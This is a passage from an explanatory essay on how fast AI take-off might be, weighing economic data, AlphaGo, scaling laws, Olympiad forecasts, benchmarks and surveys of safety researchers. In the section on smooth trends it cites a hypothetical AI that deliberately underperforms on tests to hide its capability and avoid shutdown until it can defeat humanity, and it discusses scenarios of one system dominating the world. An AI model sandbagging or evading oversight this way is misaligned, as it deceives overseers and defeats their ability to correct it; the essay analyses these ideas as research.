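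The latest figures support the view that output has not yet responded much. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to World Bank data cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate is about 0.1% of that. Revenue is only a rough guide to their contribution, because customers may gain much more than they pay, and part of the money goes to suppliers.

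Still, doubling world output in four years would take 19% annual growth, or about $22 trillion in the first year. In its prospectus, Anthropic quotes an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and calls it probably too low. Even if all of that came within five years, it would average $4.5 trillion a year, or about 4% of world output in 2025.

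Adoption by companies is rising quickly from a low level. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, as Prothom Alo reported, compared with a little over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Christiano expected this kind of rapid uptake, but these customers are a tiny share of the world's businesses.

Anthropic's staff are among the heaviest users of its products. The company says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint. Anthropic published these figures while it was trying to sell shares, and more code does not always mean more useful software. But the figures show how work in one industry could change greatly before world output does.

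Revenue growth has recently slowed. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November, and that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple Anthropic's revenue in a year. The two companies' combined revenue would have to grow nearly eightfold to reach $1 trillion, and about 76-fold to reach $10 trillion, the top of Christiano's original range.

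The revenue test and the output test could give different results. One LessWrong commenter expects this if AI arrives soon, quickly improves its own software, and nobody deliberately slows down. In that case, the commenter doubts that world growth would reach even 25% a year before AI became far more capable than humans, because there would be too few chips to run AI throughout the economy and too little time to spread it. Kokotajlo has also noted that a slow take-off in Christiano's sense is hard to reconcile with transformative AI arriving within ten years.

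If world output doubled in the four years from 2025, it would reach $236 trillion by 2029, at constant prices. If output doubles within a single year before 2029, take-off will almost certainly have been fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI companies were already earning more than $100 billion a year in 2026.

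## What AI progress since 2014 showed

Take-off will be mostly over by the time world output shows how fast it was, so safety researchers have also looked for evidence in the AI systems built since 2014. A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. It is often hard to say how much more likely, because people on all sides wrote down few probabilities in advance.

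Hanson and Christiano both expected a gradual take-off, but for different reasons. Hanson expected broad ability to require a huge number of specialised parts and much accumulated knowledge. Christiano expected smooth progress wherever many people were already investing heavily, whether the systems were simple or complicated. Some results count against Hanson's view but not Christiano's.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

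In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search program's choices and the winner of each game, which made the next round of searching stronger. Yudkowsky (2017) noted in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days and was the strongest version of AlphaGo so far.

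Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field. But AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many other firms, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero was fairly simple, and Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason must be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

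He also stressed that progress was faster than he himself had bet. By his account, Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in two years. They did so without the recursive self-improvement on which he had based most of his argument in 2008.

Hanson replied that simple tools had long been superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more good general tool and expected that broad ability would still need complicated combinations of many such tools. He thought the best evidence would be how complicated the broadest AI systems turned out to be.

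AlphaGo Zero's result is modest evidence against Hanson's view, which emphasised accumulated knowledge and so gave little reason to expect it. It is weaker evidence about take-off. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. A program cannot learn how customers will behave or whether a drug works by playing against itself.

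Christiano attributed the jump in Go playing strength to DeepMind's spending. But in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened, and that he deserved little credit for explaining it afterwards. Without a graph of playing strength against research spending, Go provides little evidence for favoring either his view or Yudkowsky's.

DeepMind's lead was also short. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which was based on DeepMind's published methods and won all 20 of its test games against top professionals. This is only weak evidence that rivals would catch up with a project that aimed to control the world, because such a project would presumably not publish its methods.

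### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Language models provided the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for, because they can do many different tasks. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes to predict the next piece of a text and measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what actually came next. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the compute, provided they did not hold back the other two. For compute, the relationship was roughly:

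loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The researchers found such trends across more than seven factors of ten.

OpenAI described GPT-3 four months later. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its loss was close to what the trend predicted, but some of its abilities improved abruptly. A version with 13 billion parameters added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full model was almost always right. The full model also got 80% of three-digit additions right, and the smaller version rarely got them right.

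The way tests are scored explains part of the contrast. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%. Its chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3% to 33% and then 77%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most reported leaps in ability came from all-or-nothing scores like this one, and that the same models improved gradually when a test gave partial credit. However, all-or-nothing scores sometimes measure what matters, because an answer with one wrong digit can be useless.

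Yudkowsky remarked that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 could be seen as many abilities emerging at the same time. He also thought Hanson's arguments had left people unprepared for a system as general as GPT-3. Christiano thought a model gets more useful with each doubling in size or year of research, and that whether society experiences a jump depends on when somebody builds the first working version. If that happens before the technology would matter a great deal, people have time to improve it gradually.

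Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in the same way about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer programs. Yudkowsky said it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best assistant on the market had not been useful. Christiano agreed that Codex was a far better demonstration than anything before it but thought it still wasn't useful. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and eventually a large increase in the speed of programming. Coding assistants improved over several years and became a large business, much as he expected. This supports Christiano only slightly, because Yudkowsky had also expected Codex to improve over the following years, though in jumps, and to attract imitators.

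GPT-3 is stronger evidence against Hanson. It used nearly the same design as GPT-2, with no separate component for translation, arithmetic or writing poems, so a broad system turned out to be fairly simple. But GPT-3 supports Hanson's other point, about accumulated knowledge, more than Go did, because it learned from hundreds of billions of words, nearly all of them written by people.

The scaling laws slightly favour Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. They describe a technology that improves predictably as companies spend more on it, but one can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss which abilities will appear or what people could do with them. Neither man had clearly predicted that larger models would keep improving so steadily. Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, who helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, with that prediction.

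### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement they could test by 2025, which was how likely an AI was to do well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. In this annual contest, school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, and about 8% of them win gold. The two men gave their odds in November 2021. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms the following February, requiring the AI to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits.

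| Event, in any contest from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches the gold standard | 8% | At least 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem, usually number six | 4% | No forecast |

Christiano first thought gold was out of reach, but he changed his mind the same week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. In some years four correct solutions are enough for gold, and several kinds of problem suit a machine that can work through a lot of routine algebra. He also guessed there was a 20% chance of a bronze or silver, and said he would not count either as a point for Yudkowsky.

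In 2024 two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They needed two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's language model Gemini had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

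OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) points out that OpenAI arranged its own grading by three former medallists, so outsiders had to trust the company on many details. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students. He noted that a team would do much better if its leader could collect many attempts, submit only the best, and quietly withdraw if none was good enough.

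Christiano had prepared for some of these problems. Shortly before the contest, he evidently wrote a comment on Manifold's prediction market about the forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, explaining when he would concede. An AI could generate many proofs, but it had to choose one by itself within the time limit. Its developers could not change the system after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best result. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

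Neither system solved problem six, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen in 2025. It had not happened in 2024 either. DeepMind's systems solved problem six that year, but problem three counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and they did not solve it.

### How much the gold medal settles

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles his credibility relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Someone who had thought there was a one-in-five chance that Yudkowsky's judgement was the better guide would now put that chance at one in three.

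Even that may be too large a change. A reader objected that each man had thought about the contest for only a few hours, and Christiano agreed that changing one's mind only a little would be reasonable. Failure to win gold was also likely under Yudkowsky's stated odds. Another reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given gold more than a 16% chance, so someone could have beaten both forecasts without any view about take-off.

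Christiano had said in advance that he thought a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard take-off from 30% to about 50%. It would suggest to him that take-off depended on engineering effort and social factors rather than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. The change in his hard take-off probability would multiply the odds by about 2.3, slightly more than the factor of two that Yudkowsky gained.

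He also gave three reasons why the contest was a poor test of his main beliefs. AI had no real track record in the contest to extrapolate from. Few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, so rapid progress there would not contradict his claim that crowded fields advance smoothly. And proving theorems isn't worth much money, so the result would be little evidence about whether valuable AI products come before dangerous ones.

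Christiano had expected that if an AI did win the medal, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year with an easy threshold. Instead, two language models won in a year that required five full solutions, so he had underestimated language models by more than his 8% forecast suggests. However, OpenAI attributed its result to general training methods and to giving the model more time to think, so the result looks more like a continuation of scaling than a special trick for mathematics.

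Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said a small team had started from an idea few people believed in, which sounds like the kind of secret Yudkowsky expects to matter. But Google got the same score on the same problems with an approach Brown called a bit different from OpenAI's. If there was a secret, at least two companies had found it or something equally good, as Christiano would expect in a field that had become crowded.

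### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

There are now several long series of measurements, which are more informative than a single contest. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests systems on unfamiliar games whose rules they must work out themselves.

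| Model | Date | Epoch AI's index | METR's time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – | 62.7% |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A later Epoch AI analysis put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. No model since the 2024 speed-up has made a jump close to those in Grace's history of technology. At 14 points a year, a jump worth ten years of progress would be 140 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41 points.

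Christiano's view predicted a record like this more clearly than Yudkowsky's did. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress on a single scale. Epoch AI's index is one possible scale, but its units have no natural meaning. A point might be worth much more at 170 than at 130, so a straight line on the index does not imply a steady effect on the world.

On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This looks like the sudden progress Yudkowsky expects. It is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2021 prediction that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

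But a percentage can exaggerate how sudden a change is, because scores barely rise until systems are close to solving the test. Odds are a better scale. If the score is treated as a chance of success, the odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 3 to 7 in late July and 5 to 3 in early September. They roughly tripled every month, both before and after July. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that even this leap could have come from steady but very fast improvement.

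New tests also tend to produce results like this. Their designers choose problems that current systems fail, so scores start near zero and there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 62.7% is the fairer comparison with other models, but the difference shows that developers can sometimes improve performance a lot without training a new model, which makes a sudden improvement easier.

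METR's time horizons are more relevant to take-off, because a system that can do long tasks can replace more human work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's recent values by up to 20%, or about a month of growth at the 89-day rate. Like the index, time horizons grew fairly smoothly, and their growth sped up.

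Time horizon measurements become unreliable for the most capable models, where they would be most useful. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A later model could be well above the trend without METR being able to tell from these tasks. A time horizon is also the task length at which a system fails half the time, and an employer would usually want it to fail much less often.

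### The turnover of leading models

Whether one project can pull away depends on how close its rivals are, as well as on how smoothly the best systems improve. According to Epoch AI's 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead, the lead on its index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If the top score rose by 14 or 15 points a year over that period, each change of leader raised it by about two points on average.

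In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind had a large technical advantage over everyone else, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating it. Which developer leads has changed since 2024, and this strongly favours Christiano's view. It also counts against the older view that one project would be far ahead of the rest of the world, at least for the kind of AI that companies sell today.

A seven-week lead is still enough to be decisive if the last stage is short. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead and needs three months to get from the crossover, where the system does most of the work of improving itself, to strong superintelligence. If the lead were seven weeks, the rival would reach the crossover about six weeks before the leader finished. But if the last stage also took only three weeks, the leader would finish about four weeks before the rival reached the crossover.

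The index also covers only the models that Epoch AI can score. A company could have a much better system that it has not released, and would have good reason to keep it private if it were close to a decisive advantage. The time between two releases is therefore only a rough guide to how far apart the companies are.

### Whether a smooth run-up predicts the ending

Yudkowsky's most general answer to this evidence is that a fast take-off can have a gradual run-up too. He argued in 2021 that whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that resembled the final one, perhaps including GPT-3. His example of a sudden event was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists didn't have to fly a small plane into a building and kill a hundred people before they could kill thousands. He said his confident predictions were about what happens after AI becomes much more capable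 than people, and that the period before then would be turbulent and hard to forecast.

This answer is reasonable, but it means Yudkowsky cannot count the early surprises in his favour and treat the smooth trends as irrelevant. Suppose the fast view gives a 40% chance of a huge, visible jump during the run-up, and the gradual view gives 10%. A jump would then multiply the odds of the fast view by four. The absence of one would multiply them by 60/90, or two-thirds, so someone who started at even odds would now give the fast view 40%. If the fast view instead makes early jumps no more likely than the gradual view does, smooth progress is not evidence against it, but AlphaGo and GPT-3 can't support it either.

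Christiano argues about self-improvement that if AI is improving smoothly when it overtakes human researchers, it should be improving at about the same rate just afterwards. The trends since 2014 support this argument because they show smooth improvement so far. They can't rule out a threshold close to when AI overtakes researchers, or a change in the rate once AI does most AI research.

Steady growth can also have sudden effects. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society within a year. Researchers later find the right measure and see that its IQ had grown at the same rate throughout.

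The smooth progress of AI since 2014 counts most against a fast take-off in which AI does little until one team finds the crucial idea. It hardly counts against Byrnes's version of fast take-off, because he expects the decisive system to use a different method, whose progress would not appear in today's trends until late.

Alexander describes another way the trends could mislead. In his example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it expects to need 800 to defeat humanity. If it thinks people would shut it down once they knew how capable it was, its best plan is to do badly on their tests for a year. Its scores would then make progress seem to have slowed.

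## How far opinion moved, and whether minds or membership changed

AI progress since 2014 has given safety researchers some reason to expect a gradual take-off, and several close observers of the debate think opinion has moved that way. They are probably right, but no one has surveyed the same community on the same take-off question throughout the period. Any estimate of the size of the shift is therefore a guess, and its cause is even harder to establish.

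The claim that gradualism became the majority view on LessWrong, for example, is only an impression. About 13 years after Yudkowsky first debated Hanson, one user wrote that gradual take-off had gone "from a minority to a majority position", though not by an overwhelming margin, and that this was mainly because of Christiano. The user didn't know whether there had been a similar shift among alignment researchers, and the only data they could remember came from a thread of readers' predictions that they could no longer find. The person they were arguing with had roughly the same impression and knew of a group that had surveyed contributors to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, but the group had not published an analysis.

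Alignment researchers misjudge some of their colleagues' views. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) describes a survey in which about 125 alignment researchers gave their own opinions and then predicted the community's. They generally did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that the community would see safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible. They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which put questions to a panel of 15 researchers and to forum readers, likewise reports that people had very different intuitions about where the community stood.

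### Surveys of safety researchers

Three studies come closest to measuring the community's views on take-off. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in August 2020. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), team members responded to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. McLean interviewed safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI.

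| When | Who took part | Question closest to take-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers, out of 135 invited | If AI leads to an existential catastrophe, how likely is it that a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world? | Median between 10% and 12.5% |
| 2022 | 8 members of DeepMind's alignment team | Do fast gains in capability seem likely? | Opinions differed |
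| March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 safety experts, none from MIRI | Will AI progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 thought it likely, 1 unlikely |

These questions are too different to form a trend. Someone who expected several AI systems to take off together could have given the 2020 scenario 10%, then told McLean three years later that a very fast take-off was likely, without having changed their mind. Other surveys were about danger rather than speed. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked people from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations how likely a catastrophe was.

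The 2020 survey is the most informative of the three. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divided the probability among six options. In one, which the organisers named after Bostrom's book, a single system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The others were war, deliberate misuse, AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want, AI systems that learn to seek influence and later fail disastrously, and anything else. The five named scenarios had similar medians, and "other scenarios" had the highest, at 20%. A quarter of respondents gave the scenario named after the book 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more.

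By 2020, few safety researchers thought the best-known story of 2014 was the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe. But they weren't very sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). The question was also hard to interpret. Carlier and colleagues admitted in a footnote that naming the scenario after the book was probably a mistake, since Bostrom describes many others. They also conceded that their definition of a catastrophe included cases in which people use AI too little, and that they should have made this clear.

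In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single-system scenario since their first year in the field. The arrival of newcomers cannot explain this, because respondents were comparing their current views with their own earlier ones. If they remembered correctly, most of them had changed their minds.

Doubts about a fast take-off may not explain the change, though. Carlier and colleagues suggested that respondents had perhaps come to think other disasters would happen first, and noted that nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Suppose a researcher in 2015 knows of two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and gives a 60% probability to a single system quickly dominating the world and 40% to misuse. By 2020 she has read about three more and gives each of them 15%. If she reduces the first two in proportion,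 the single-system scenario falls to 33%, although she has no new doubts about a fast take-off.

The DeepMind responses distinguish speed from discontinuity more clearly. Yudkowsky's list includes the claim that fast capability gains seem likely and could break many safety measures at once. One team member agreed, and expected both AI development and the wider world to get "very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level. Another mostly agreed but added that fast need not mean discontinuous, and a third doubted that fast gains were likely. The team listed whether capabilities would increase smoothly among the sources of its biggest disagreements.

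These comments came from eight people at one company, so they show which positions safety researchers held in 2022 but not how common each was. The person who ran the survey later guessed that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved slightly further from Yudkowsky's, but had not repeated the survey to check. They had hoped other groups would try it, but knew of none that had.

McLean's four-to-one split in favour of a hard take-off covers only five of his 17 interviewees. He did not raise every topic in every interview, so the other 12 cannot count for either side. He also asked about a take-off in which AI systems that can do AI research reach superintelligence within months, days or hours. David Krueger, an academic researcher, thought it highly plausible that less than a month would separate disruptive but manageable AI from superhuman systems "running amok". Ajeya Cotra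 expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, which would be a moderate take-off on Bostrom's scale.

McLean approached some staff at MIRI, the organisation best known for expecting a sudden take-off, but none were available. If they had taken part, the share who thought a hard take-off likely might have been higher. The 2020 survey did invite people from MIRI.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

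Surveys of AI researchers in general go back further, but most respondents do not work on preventing catastrophe. Between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people whose expertise in AI varied, and 170 answered. The median answers gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years. Respondents therefore thought a fast take-off was possible but unlikely. In a book published at about the same time, Bostrom called an explosive take-off likely.

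According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative areas put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Researchers who found the subject silly may not have replied, which would make the respondents more worried than the profession as a whole.

Grace and her colleagues later ran a series of larger surveys, the closest thing to a repeated measurement. They approached 1,634 experts for the first, in 2016, and received 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that answers about an intelligence explosion stayed fairly stable across the series. In the most recent survey it cites, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of "high-level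 machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Müller and Bostrom asked how capable machines would become, while Grace asked how fast technology in general would advance, so the change from 10% in the first survey to 20% in the second does not mean that researchers became twice as confident. Answers within Grace's series, where the questions are comparable, show no big move in either direction, even though machine learning changed enormously between 2016 and 2023. But Grace's question is about what happens after machines outperform people at everything, so it does not measure any change in how suddenly researchers expect such machines to arrive.

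These surveys also bear on the safety community, because many of its newer members came from machine learning. If the newcomers were typical of their profession, most of them would have doubted that an intelligence explosion would quickly follow human-level AI. But people who switch to safety research are probably more worried than their former colleagues, and may also expect faster progress.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many did not know the basic concepts of AI safety. Such people could answer a question about take-off without having heard the arguments for either side.

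Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research by themselves, but their predictions diverged after that point. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, although they disagreed widely about its timing and speed. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

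Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed. They found some by searching for papers about "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through contacts at a training programme for safety researchers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people who have thought about an intelligence explosion describe it than of how many AI researchers expect one.

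### Ngo's explanations

Richard Ngo was new to AI safety when he tried in 2019 to describe how its arguments had changed. He thought a larger share of safety researchers now expected a slow take-off. They also wrote less about recursive self-improvement and more about what would happen as developers used more hardware. He stressed that he had a limited view of the field's history, and he suggested three possible explanations:

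- The founders had not changed their minds, but their arguments had attracted new people who then disagreed and developed their own.
- Some of the founders had changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the founders, or the founders had overemphasised some of their beliefs, so only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo said he would be surprised if any one of these accounted for most of the change. Another participant thought the change was mostly a matter of emphasis. On this view, successes in narrow areas of AI had made it more plausible that people could build a superintelligence directly, one ability at a time, so writers had less need for recursive self-improvement to explain how an AI could become so powerful.

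Adamczewski, who worked on the subject at Bostrom's institute, examined the arguments in more detail and found that the case in *Superintelligence* needed a discontinuity in several places. Without one, a single system would struggle to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Developers could also learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, and would probably catch some of those systems in failed attempts to deceive them. Christiano and Grace still worried that AI might pursue the wrong goals, but without assuming a discontinuity. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually destroys what people value.

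Adamczewski noted that writers had generally worked out the later arguments in less detail, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person. One reader added that many people who worked on the sudden scenario probably thought it less than 50% likely, but still likely enough to prepare for. A person's research and the essays they cite therefore can't show what kind of take-off they expect.

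A commenter on Adamczewski's work suggested that the definition of the AI safety community had changed. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was that bad people would use AI, but few would have counted them as part of the community. By 2019, more of them were included. If the commenter is right, this change in membership could have shifted the community's average opinion even if nobody changed their views.

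Jacob Steinhardt may be an example. In 2013, as a graduate student, he told Yudkowsky that safety work could come late in an AI project. He did not need to abandon that opinion to become a well-known safety researcher, because the field grew to include the kind of work he had in mind.

### How the community grew

Machine-learning researchers began to join the AI safety community in larger numbers after January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit less than a year old, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Leading AI researchers met people from MIRI and Bostrom's institute there. Thousands of people signed the resulting open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and that summer it divided about $7 million among 37 research projects, many at universities.

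In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He had been speaking publicly about the dangers of AI since 2013. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge the same year as Russell's centre. OpenAI and DeepMind also hired safety researchers, so people could now work on AI safety without joining an institution whose founder expected a sudden take-off.

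*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016, gave these researchers something to work on. Its six authors, who included Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano, described faults that could occur in fairly ordinary systems. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or shut off its vision because its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. The authors argued that researchers could study such accidents productively without discussing extreme scenarios. A machine-learning researcher could work on one of the paper's problems without ever forming an opinion about take-off.

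New members can greatly change the share of a community that holds a view, even if nobody changes their mind. As an invented example, suppose a community has 50 members, 70% of whom expect a sudden jump, and another 450 people join, 30% of whom expect one. Now 170 of the 500 members (35 + 135) expect a sudden jump, so the share has fallen from 70% to 34%.

In this example, later changes of mind among the founders would barely affect the overall share of believers. If all 35 founders who believed in a jump gave up the idea, the share would fall by only another seven percentage points, to 27%. A survey of the whole community would therefore show almost nothing about how persuasive the founders had found the evidence. Researchers would have to ask the founders directly or record when each respondent joined.

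AE Studio's survey suggests that turnover has been high enough for changes in membership to matter. About 60% of the alignment researchers surveyed had been involved for less than two years, so they had joined since about 2022. Most of the researchers surveyed were under 30, so they were teenagers or younger in 2014. These people cannot have held one view of take-off as safety researchers in 2014 and another ten years later. The real share of newcomers may be lower, because AE Studio recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which busy senior researchers may be less likely to answer.

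New members can also change the minds of old ones, so entry and persuasion are hard to separate. Kokotajlo thought that Christiano had won part of the argument "by default", because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano published detailed accounts of his own. He thought some optimism bias had probably helped too. He did not think the change came from people considering all the arguments and deciding that Christiano's kind of disaster was more likely. He partly blamed himself, since he had disagreed with Christiano and Grace's essays on take-off and considered a point-by-point reply, but had never written one.

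If he is right, a real change of opinion could be weak evidence of which side had the better case. Yudkowsky did answer Christiano at length in 2021. Surveys of the community just before and just after their debate could have shown whether opinion on take-off moved back, but nobody ran any.

Kokotajlo's discussion also supports Ngo's suggestion that people had misread the founders. The person he was talking to thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected some team to discover a last piece of deep mathematics and quickly build an AGI. Kokotajlo, who had pre-ordered *Superintelligence*, had always taken that scenario as an example of how fast things could go. He thought they mainly expected the leading project to stay ahead because investors had missed an opportunity and rivals were slow to follow. The other person reread the book's chapters on take-off and found Bostrom frustratingly non-committal.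 It is difficult to say how far opinion has moved from the founders' views when two careful readers disagree about what those views were.

### Documented changes of mind

People's own clear statements about how their views changed are better evidence than surveys of strangers, but few exist, and they point in different directions. Tomasik moved towards a soft take-off in 2014. Ngo moved slightly towards a very fast one after examining Christiano's reply about chimpanzees. Before an AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, Christiano had said that such a result would make him think a hard take-off more likely.

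The most notable apparent admission of error came from Yudkowsky. He had long argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to humans but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, and many readers concluded that AI would cross it very quickly. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one user called this Yudkowsky's most obvious mistake and complained that he had never addressed it publicly. Another user objected that the original essay was about the size of the gap, not how long AI would take to cross it. The critic then apologised for misreading a recent tweet in which Yudkowsky did seem to admit the error.

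Yudkowsky joined the discussion to confirm that the critic had understood him correctly and that he had been "wrong about how long it would take" for AI to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein. This concession is significant because Christiano's case for a run-up depends on AI spending years in the human range, when it can be useful without being overwhelming.

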